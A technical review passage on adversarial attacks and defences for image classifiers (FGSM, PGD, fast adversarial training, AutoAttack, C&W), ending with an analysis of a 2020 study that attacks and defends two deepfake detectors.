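Goodfellow and colleagues computed two losses for each training image, one on the image itself and one on its FGSM version, and trained the network on a weighted average of the two:

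α J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5 and tried no other value because this first guess worked well enough. The algorithm recomputes the perturbation at every training step using the current weights.

With ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also cut the error on ordinary digits from 1.14% to 0.78% in a larger network with 1,600 units per layer. When an attack succeeded, though, the trained network still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 81.4%.

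Two control networks were trained on images with random noise of the same size. The first network's training images had ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and it misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM digits. The second network's training images had noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and it misclassified 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel, so adding noise rarely produces a difficult training example.

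For logistic regression, the effect of adversarial training has an exact formula. Let the two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let m = y(w·x + b) be the margin, which is positive when the classification is correct. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). FGSM lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the loss on attacked images is log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − m)). This penalizes large weights, much like L1 weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But the adversarial penalty fades once the margin comfortably exceeds ε‖w‖₁, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. In maxout networks, a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer kept the training error above 5%, whereas adversarial training worked well with an ε of 0.25.

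In the 2014 results, digits perturbed with the original network's gradient fooled the adversarially trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than digits perturbed with the trained network's own gradient (17.9%). This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker who has the target's parameters should do better than one who uses another network's.

### ImageNet and label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) moved from small images of digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and to Inception v3, a network of realistic size. Without adversarial training, the network misclassified 63% to 69% of images under FGSM for budgets ε from 2/255 to 32/255. Increasing ε sixteenfold made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with a loss that keeps rising linearly.

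The basic iterative method is an iterated version of FGSM. It changes each pixel value by 1/255 per step, recomputes the gradient after each step, and keeps every value within ε of the original. At ε = 16/255 it takes 20 steps. In one comparison at this budget, FGSM produced an error rate of 65% and the basic iterative method 78%. A variant that repeatedly steps toward the class the network considers least likely reached nearly 100%. These rates include the roughly 22% of photographs that the network misclassifies without any attack.

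For adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed ε resisted only that ε. Their preferred training attack was a single step toward the least likely class. The table gives the share of test images that Inception v3 then classified correctly, with ε = 16/255 for all three attacks:

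| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step toward the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps toward the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The trained network was almost as accurate against single-step attacks as on unaltered photographs, but the training gave it practically no protection against iterated attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples, but this took a lot of computation and did not help in their experiments.

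When they used FGSM itself as the training attack, the results were too good. The network classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs correctly and 88.7% of photographs attacked by FGSM at ε = 8/255. They named this effect label leaking and explained it roughly as follows:

1. FGSM computes the loss from the correct label, so the pattern of its perturbation depends on that label.
2. During training, the network repeatedly sees such patterns together with the labels that produced them.
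3. A single gradient-sign step is a simple and predictable transformation, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.
4. Someone who tests the network with FGSM also uses the correct labels, and thereby adds the same clue to every test image.

The effect disappeared when training and testing both used a step toward the least likely class, which doesn't require the correct label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unaltered photographs and 73.4% on attacked ones at ε = 8/255. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 and found the same effect, but for only 79 of 10,000 digits, too few for anyone to notice at the time.

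"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends testing with the label that the network predicts instead of the correct label, so that the attack no longer raises accuracy. But the two labels are the same for every image that the network already classifies correctly, so the perturbation is the same too. Because a deepfake detector has only two classes, a step toward the least likely class is also identical to FGSM on those images. A tester who suspects label leaking in a detector therefore needs an iterated attack.

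Kurakin and colleagues did find that the attacks that defeated their trained network transferred poorly. Between two copies of Inception v3 at ε = 16/255, FGSM examples that fooled the first copy also fooled the second 56% of the time, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterated attack that targets the least likely class. This was reassuring because, if single-step attacks no longer worked and iterated attacks did not transfer, an attacker without the network's parameters would have few options left.

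### Gradient masking and the random step

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested this reasoning on the same adversarially trained network and found it wrong. A single step computed on the network itself, at ε = 16/256, raised its error rate to 26.6%, not far above the 22.0% on unaltered photographs. The same kind of step computed on an ordinary Inception v4 raised the network's error rate to 36.3%. This gap of almost ten percentage points was larger than the small discrepancy found in 2014.

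In their explanation, a model can reach a low loss on FGSM examples in two ways, and training on single-step examples rewards both equally. The model can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget does much harm. Its loss surface can also bend so sharply near each image that the gradient gives the attack a poor direction. This second case is called gradient masking, because the model still has weaknesses but its gradient no longer points to them.

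An invented example with one pixel value and a budget of 0.030 shows the problem:

| Change to the value | −0.030 | −0.015 | −0.002 | 0 | +0.002 | +0.015 | +0.030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

At the original value, the loss rises slightly as the value increases, so FGSM adds 0.030. This lowers the loss to 0.05. If an attacker first moves the value to −0.015, the loss there rises as the value decreases, and using the other half of the budget in that direction brings the loss to 2.00.

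Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack. It spends part of the budget, α, on a step whose signs are random, and the rest on a gradient-sign step from the new point x′:

x′ = x + α · (random signs)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x′, y))

The attack still needs only one gradient computation. For ImageNet they used the version that steps toward the least likely class, with α = ε/2. The error rates were as follows:

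| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Most of the apparent robustness vanished when the attack started a short distance from the original image. Two gradient steps worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step against the ordinary network, as expected, but the reverse was true for the adversarially trained network. Its gradient at the original image was therefore a worse guide for the first step than a random direction.

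The average length of the gradient was greater in the trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10). This counts against a flatter loss as the explanation for the trained network's apparent robustness, which would have made it truly harder to attack. Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks, causing an error rate of 31.1% in Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for those from the ordinary Inception v3. The training had therefore made the attack itself less effective, rather than only teaching the network to recognise one kind of perturbation.

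Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the adversarial training examples using other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained could not weaken those examples by distorting its own loss surface. For a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the worst error rate under transfer attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, and the error rate on unaltered photographs was 20.2%. The resulting model came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences. Its protection covered only transfer attacks, and it remained vulnerable to white-box attacks that iterate or begin with a random step. Tramèr and colleagues advised researchers to test every defence with both white-box and transfer attacks.

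### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation δ of each image, and the outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. E is the average over images and their labels. If the loss is low at the true inner maximum, it is low for every perturbation within the budget. FGSM replaces that maximum with the result of one linear step, and a low loss there does not guarantee a low loss for other perturbations within the budget.

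PGD, with its many small steps, approximates the maximum better. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + a sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

where a is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. With ε = 8/255 and a = 2/255, a pixel value of 100 can climb to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and a further step to 110 ends at 108 again. Apart from the random start, this is the basic iterative method.

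Testers often run PGD from several starting points and keep the most damaging result. In the one-pixel example, a run of very small steps from +0.015 would climb to the bump at +0.002 and get stuck there. A second run from −0.015 would reach the loss of 2.00.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does. Their evidence came from a few images and networks and could not exclude isolated points with a much higher loss.

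They then trained networks on PGD examples, which gave the following accuracies:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Stronger PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

An MNIST network without adversarial training had an accuracy of 6.4% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, testing with FGSM overestimated the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack by about ten points, although the network showed no sign of the masking that Tramèr and colleagues had found. Networks trained on FGSM examples at these budgets had no resistance to PGD. When ε was small, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, and in those cases training on FGSM examples was reasonable.

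*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* also argues against relying on FGSM alone as a test. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. But an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

PGD training became the standard form of adversarial training, which researchers have since tried on deepfake detectors. With seven steps, PGD training takes eight gradient computations per batch, seven for the perturbation and one for the weights, while FGSM training takes two. PGD training also needs large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label.

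### Fast training with a random start

By 2020, most researchers considered FGSM too weak to train on. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a small change made it work. They started each perturbation at a random point within the budget, computed the gradient there, took one step of 1.25ε and clipped the result back to the budget. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they obtained these results:

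| Training attack | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps, fast schedule | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| PGD, 7 steps, as in 2017 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |

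The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts in every row except the last. The accuracy in the last row comes from Mądry and colleagues, who used a different network and a weaker test.

Wong and colleagues describe their FGSM training as just as effective as PGD training. That holds for the 2017 PGD result, but PGD training on the same fast schedule was 4.6 points more accurate under attack. Most of the time saving came from changes unrelated to FGSM: a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. Together, these let training finish in far fewer passes over the data. With these changes, PGD training took 17.5 minutes to reach 45% accuracy under attack, and FGSM training took 6.3 minutes.

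After the earlier failures, a reader could suspect gradient masking again. Wong and colleagues checked for it using small MNIST networks, for which an exact solver can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. The proof doesn't depend on gradients, so masking cannot affect it. At ε = 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of test digits for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. The solver was too slow at ε = 0.3 and for larger datasets, so the evidence there still consists of failed attacks.

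On ImageNet, they compared their FGSM training with "free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights. At ε = 2/255, FGSM training reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD in 12 hours, while free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours. At ε = 4/255, free training was slightly more accurate, with 31.1% against 30.2%.

Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on their random-step attack, and it classified only 18.0% of digits correctly under PGD. When Wong and colleagues repeated that recipe ten times, the results varied widely, averaging 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points. Wong and colleagues' own recipe averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation below one point. Unlike the earlier recipe, it lets the random start lie anywhere in the budget and uses a gradient step of the full length ε instead of half.

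### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.00% in the table show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A model trained on FGSM examples becomes fairly robust at first. Then, within an epoch or two (one or two passes over the training data), it loses all resistance to PGD but stays resistant to FGSM.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average losses under the two attacks had stayed within 5% of each other. Someone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have thought the model had become twice as robust.

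A check that takes little computation detects the collapse. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under the attack dropped. When training used no random start, stopping early left a model with 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.1%, compared with 85.2% after full training.

To find the cause, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the input gradient changes within the budget. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between two gradients,

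cos(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), ∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y))

averaged over images and over random perturbations η within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. FGSM had been a good approximation of the inner maximum for 22 epochs and then abruptly became useless.

The same thing happened in a network with one layer and four filters, which made the cause visible. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies faint noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify any such filter in deep networks, so this mechanism may be only part of the cause there.

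Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because the model needs to see perturbations from the whole budget, including pixel changes smaller than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disagreed with this explanation. They trained a model on PGD examples with every pixel change pushed to exactly +ε or −ε. Its accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so changes of varied sizes are unnecessary.

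Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. At ε = 8/255, the average length matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Training with this smaller step and no randomness gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

However, perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation. In Tramèr and colleagues' attack with α = ε/2, the random and gradient steps cancel for about half of the pixel values, so the total perturbation is shorter than in Wong and colleagues' method. Training on this attack still failed on MNIST. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran their own comparison only on CIFAR-10.

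FGSM training with a random start also fails, but at larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and the random-start version up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start version's accuracy under PGD was zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of λ(1 − gradient alignment) to the training loss, which keeps the gradient from changing direction sharply within the perturbation budget. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse at any budget they tried, up to 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. The benefit is greatest at large budgets. At ε = 16/255, FGSM training with GradAlign came close to the 30.7% accuracy under PGD that ten-step PGD training reached, while random-start training with early stopping reached 22.2%.

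Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because the penalty contains a gradient that the algorithm has to differentiate to update the weights. In Wong and colleagues' timings, an epoch of seven-step PGD training took about four times as long as an epoch of FGSM training, so GradAlign loses most of the time that FGSM saves over PGD.

Collapse does not always occur, either. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none at 2/255 or 4/255, even without GradAlign. At 6/255, the random-start version collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the opposite of the pattern on CIFAR-10. They were unable to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

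Later work tried to get the same stability with less computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that aligning the network's logits instead of its gradients halved the training time and gave better results than GradAlign. They then dropped the alignment and just added noise to the image before computing the attack. The 2020 methods are still the usual baselines. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, includes both, with the original step of 10/255 for random-start FGSM and a λ of 0.2 for GradAlign.

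### AutoAttack and the minimum test

PGD replaced FGSM as the usual test of robustness, but it can fail too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

Attacks that use cross-entropy can fail simply because a detector's scores are large. Suppose a detector gives an image scores of 2 for "fake" and 0 for "real". Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes no labels, but the probability of "real" becomes about e^(−200), which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The probability of "fake" becomes exactly 1, and the loss and all its slopes become exactly 0. The sign of 0 is 0, so neither FGSM nor PGD changes any pixels. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which the gradient vanished in this way for almost every pixel value. Dividing its scores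 by a constant made PGD effective again.

Their alternative, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and leaves the tester no settings to choose:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls, using cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled;
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
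- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times.

The last of these is a safeguard against gradient masking. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. Many of the original evaluations used PGD or weaker attacks such as FGSM. Some evaluations that were meant to follow the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues still overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein attribute this to the need to tune an attack separately for each defence.

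AutoAttack has since become the standard way to compare defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate from any attack. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. A defence with unusual components may also need to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and computed through it.

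AutoAttack's rescaling-proof loss doesn't work on a deepfake detector with two classes, because it divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and the detector has no third score. Researchers have to replace or adapt the loss, and results from different studies may depend on how they do so.

### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM remains useful as a first check because it needs so little computation. For an image that resists every attempt, AutoAttack needs 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries, while FGSM needs one gradient. If a model fails under FGSM, running stronger attacks can only add detail to that result.

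The error rate under FGSM is a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. If FGSM makes a model misclassify 60% of images at some ε, the worst perturbations within the same ε cause at least that many errors, and possibly far more. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the error rate was 43.9% under FGSM and 54.2% under 20-step PGD. For the collapsed model of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the two rates were 13.3% and 100%.

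FGSM can also reveal a faulty evaluation. In a white-box attack, PGD uses many more gradients than FGSM within the same budget, so it should do at least as much damage. If FGSM does more, the tester has probably chosen a poor step size for PGD, or the model's gradients are misleading. Tramèr and colleagues made a similar comparison on their ensemble-trained networks and found that two gradient steps again did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step. They took this as evidence that the gradients had become meaningful. Two other warning signs are higher accuracy on attacked images than on unaltered ones and a transfer attack that does more damage than a white-box attack of the same kind.

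In transfer attacks, FGSM can beat PGD without any fault in the test, because it often transfers better than an iterated attack. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, the size of its lead depended on which images they counted. In transfers between two copies of Inception v3, FGSM led the iterated attack by 56% to 46% among images that had fooled the first copy, but only by 52% to 51% among all attacked images.

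## The 2020 test on two deepfake detectors

In 2020, Gandhi and Jain attacked two deepfake detectors with FGSM and a much slower attack. FGSM again had the advantage in transfer attacks, but in only one of the two directions they tried. They then tested two defences. Around the same time, Carlini and Farid attacked image detectors by other methods, and Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) attacked video detectors in *Adversarial Deepfakes*.

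### The images and the detectors

Gandhi and Jain collected 10,000 pictures of faces. Half were photographs drawn at random from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and half were deepfakes they made. The usual face-swapping method trains one encoder for all faces and a separate decoder for each person, which requires many pictures of each person. They avoided this by using an existing program, the Few-Shot Face Translation GAN, which needs only one picture of each of the two people. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is an image generator trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real images. This use of "adversarial" is unrelated to adversarial examples.

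Gandhi and Jain made the detectors from two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, by replacing each one's thousand outputs with two, "real" and "fake". They trained both for five epochs on three quarters of the images and tested them on the other 2,500, half of which were fakes. VGG classified 99.7% of the test images correctly and ResNet 93.2%. Five epochs were probably too few for ResNet, since a copy trained for ten more epochs, with some of the images blurred, reached 98.7%.

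All the fakes came from one generator. A detector can do very well on such a test by learning the traces that generator leaves, or any incidental difference between its output and the CelebA photographs. Gandhi and Jain did not test the detectors on fakes from another source, so their results may not hold for detectors trained on a wider mixture.

Gandhi and Jain attacked only the fake images, and in the transfer attacks they used each detector as the surrogate for the other. Both detectors were trained on the same 7,500 images, which makes transfer easier than it would be for an attacker who has to collect their own data. Gandhi and Jain state this assumption. They add that knowing the correct labels is about as useful as knowing the target's own outputs, because both detectors classified over 94% of their training images correctly. Even with the correct labels, an attacker would still need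 the images.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

FGSM fixes the size of the change and accepts whatever damage results. The C&W attack instead looks for the smallest change that fools the model. Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, with versions for three norms, and Gandhi and Jain used the Euclidean one. For a fake image x and a detector with the logits Z_fake and Z_real, the attack looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

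‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′)

f(x′) = max(Z_fake(x′) − Z_real(x′), −κ)

The first term penalises large changes. The function f is positive while the detector classifies the image as fake, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Once the "real" logit exceeds the "fake" logit by κ, f stops falling, so widening the gap further does not improve the objective. The constant c weights fooling the detector against keeping the change small.

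The invented detector with 150,528 slopes of magnitude 0.001 illustrates the effects of c and κ. Suppose its single logit is the gap Z_fake − Z_real, which is 2 for the original fake. With κ = 0 and c below about 27, the attack stops short of the boundary because going further would add more to the first term than it would subtract from the second. At c = 27, the attack changes every value by 0.0133 and reaches the boundary, and a larger c gives the same result. With κ = 2, the attack continues until the detector gives the fake an 88% probability of being real, which requires twice the change to each value and twice the c.

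The objective resembles the one that Szegedy and colleagues minimised in 2013, with logits in place of the cross-entropy loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible functions for this term and found cross-entropy a poor choice. When a network is confident, its probabilities hardly change near the original image, so c must be very large before the attack changes anything. The slope then grows steeply as the image nears the boundary, and with such a large c the attack no longer keeps the change small. With logits, one value of c can serve for the whole search, because the logit of the target class changed almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

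No formula gives the answer for a real network, so the attack runs a gradient-based optimiser many times and uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works. It also replaces each pixel value with ½(tanh ω + 1) and optimises ω. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 for any ω, so the optimiser never gets stuck at a clipping limit.

Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 iterations per value. Gandhi and Jain tried five values between 100 and 10,000, with at most 1,000 iterations each. Their search required up to 5,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM, and took around two minutes. At that rate, one pass over the 1,250 test fakes takes about 42 hours. Using fewer iterations probably did little harm, because Carlini and Wagner's optimiser came within 5% of the best result after 1,000 iterations in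 92% of cases.

Gandhi and Jain set κ to 200 after trying values up to 500 and weighing the drop in accuracy against visible distortion. A gap of 200 between the logits would put the probability of "fake" at about e^(−200). However, they describe a search that accepts any c for which f falls below zero, which requires only a misclassification. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library, gives a stricter rule that the gap must reach κ.

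The C&W attack became known for breaking defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network, which made the logits of Carlini and Wagner's test network about 80 times larger. Attacks that relied on cross-entropy then failed because its gradients rounded to zero. The C&W attack uses the logits directly and succeeded on every image. Croce and Hein later found the same rounding fault in another defence.

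### What the attacks did

The table gives the share of the test fakes that each detector still labelled as fake:

| Attack | Computed on | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.7% | 95.4% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | the detector itself | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | the other detector | 8.9% | 20.8% |
| C&W | the detector itself | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| C&W | the other detector | 26.6% | 4.6% |

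These figures include every test fake, even the few that a detector missed without an attack. Those few change the figures only slightly, because VGG missed only 0.3% of the unaltered fakes and ResNet missed 4.6%.

A single gradient step of 0.02, or about five grey levels, got every fake past VGG. Against ResNet it failed on 7.5% of the fakes, or about 94 images, all of which the C&W attack got past the detector. Those images may have needed a second gradient calculation, or just a change larger than 0.02. The C&W attack doesn't limit the size of the change, so its success doesn't show which they needed.

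C&W perturbations computed on VGG reduced ResNet's accuracy to 4.6%, lower than the 7.5% left by FGSM perturbations computed on ResNet itself. Larger C&W perturbations could explain the difference, since the attack had no size limit and Gandhi and Jain do not report how large its perturbations were. If both attacks had the same limit on perturbation size, the result would suggest that ResNet's gradients were misleading.

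They also don't say whether they rounded the altered images to 8 bits before testing them. Rounding should hardly affect an FGSM change of five grey levels, but Carlini and Wagner found that rounding slightly weakened their own attack, and they restored its strength with a further search over single pixel values.

### Why FGSM transferred better to VGG

Perturbations computed on ResNet left VGG with 8.9% accuracy when made with FGSM and 26.6% when made with C&W. The difference is about 220 of the 1,250 fakes, far too many to be due to the choice of test images. Gandhi and Jain "suspect" that the C&W attack overfits to ResNet, meaning that it exploits details of ResNet's loss that VGG doesn't share, but they ran no experiment to test this.

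Research on other classifiers makes the overfitting explanation plausible. Kurakin and colleagues had offered it as one possible reason iterated attacks transfer poorly, also without testing it. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) provides more direct evidence. Iterated FGSM attacks computed on Inception v3 gradually became less successful against other networks as the number of steps rose from one to ten. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) adds that a single step has the opposite problem, since it fits the surrogate too loosely to fool it reliably.

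All of that evidence concerns iterated FGSM, though, and the C&W attack can be made to transfer by raising κ. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and computed perturbations on one of them. The success rate on the other rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. An attack that runs for many iterations can therefore still transfer if it is set to produce a confident mistake. Gandhi and Jain used a κ of 200, which isn't comparable with Carlini and Wagner's 20 because the logits of different networks have different scales.

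The conjecture also does not easily explain the results in the reverse direction. C&W perturbations computed on VGG transferred to ResNet much better than FGSM perturbations did, reducing its accuracy to 4.6%, compared with 20.8% for FGSM. If C&W overfits in general, it should have overfitted to VGG as well. The conjecture therefore requires a reason why C&W would overfit to ResNet in particular, and Gandhi and Jain do not give one.

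The size of the perturbations may explain part of the difference. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, whereas the C&W attack is designed to change the image as little as possible. On Inception v3, whose inputs have 268,203 values, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack with κ = 0 needed an average 2-norm of 0.32. An FGSM step of 0.02 on an image of that size has a 2-norm of about 10. Larger perturbations transfer more often. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled ε from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%. Gandhi and Jain used κ = 200, so their C&W perturbations were presumably much larger than 0.32, but without their sizes it is impossible to tell whether FGSM had an advantage.

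VGG may also be more sensitive to sign steps. FGSM did more damage to VGG than to ResNet in both the white-box and the transfer attack. With only two detectors, every transferred attack on VGG came from ResNet, so a weak surrogate and a resistant target would produce the same result. A third detector would have helped to separate these explanations. Running the C&W attack with fewer iterations but the same perturbation size would also have helped, because it should transfer better if overfitting is the cause.

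### Penalising the slopes of the logits

The first defence, Lipschitz regularisation, tries to make the detector less sensitive to small changes. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its value never changes by more than a fixed constant times the distance between two inputs. Gandhi and Jain trained ResNet with an extra term in the loss:

J_aug = J + (λ / CN) · Σᵢ ‖∇ₓZᵢ‖₂²

Zᵢ is the logit of class i, C is the number of classes (two) and N is the number of pixel values. The extra term is λ times the average squared slope of the logits, so training must keep the slopes small while learning to classify the images. Smaller slopes reduce the damage that the linear approximation predicts. For FGSM, that damage depends on the gradient's 1-norm, which is at most √N times the 2-norm used in the penalty, so a low enough penalty limits both norms.

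Woods, Chen and Teuscher introduced the method in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019). They warned that small slopes at the training images guarantee little in a network of ReLU units. The slope of such a unit changes abruptly, so the loss can start to rise steeply arbitrarily close to an image where its slope is zero. They therefore combined the penalty with a smoother unit and, in some experiments, with adversarial training, while Gandhi and Jain describe only the penalty.

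They trained one ResNet for each of four values of λ. The second column of the table, calculated from their figures for real photographs, gives the rate of false alarms without an attack. The other columns give accuracy on fakes:

| λ | Real photographs called fake | No attack | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM | Transferred C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9% | 95.4% | 7.5% | 20.8% | 4.6% |
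| 5 | 9.2% | 99.3% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 91.4% | 12.7% | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| 500 | 15.6% | 90.6% | 9.0% | 53.2% | 19.8% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 94.2% | 1.9% | 12.8% | 16.7% |

The best results against FGSM were 26.5% in the white-box attack and 53.2% in the transfer attack, from different models. Gandhi and Jain report four-model averages of 12.5% and 31.5%, respectively, and conclude that the regularised detectors remain impractical for real use.

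Accuracy under white-box FGSM fell each time the penalty weight λ increased, and at λ = 5,000 it was lower than with no penalty. The linear argument implies the opposite. The penalty may have flattened the loss only at the training images, as Woods and colleagues warned. Chance may also have contributed, since the table has one training run per value of λ. Accuracy over all unaltered test images was lowest at λ = 500 (87.5%) and highest at λ = 5,000 (96.2%), which is hard to explain as an effect of the penalty.

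False-alarm rates may explain part of the regularised models' improvement under transferred attacks. The four models rank in the same order by accuracy under transferred FGSM as by false-alarm rate, with λ = 500 highest on both and λ = 5,000 lowest. Gandhi and Jain attacked only fakes, so a detector that labels more images fake scores better under attack without being more robust. False-alarm rates can't explain all of the improvement, because the model at λ = 5 had nearly the same rate as the ordinary ResNet and caught twice as many of the attacked fakes. The results for transferred C&W don't follow the pattern either. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates would have shown how much of the improvement came from robustness.

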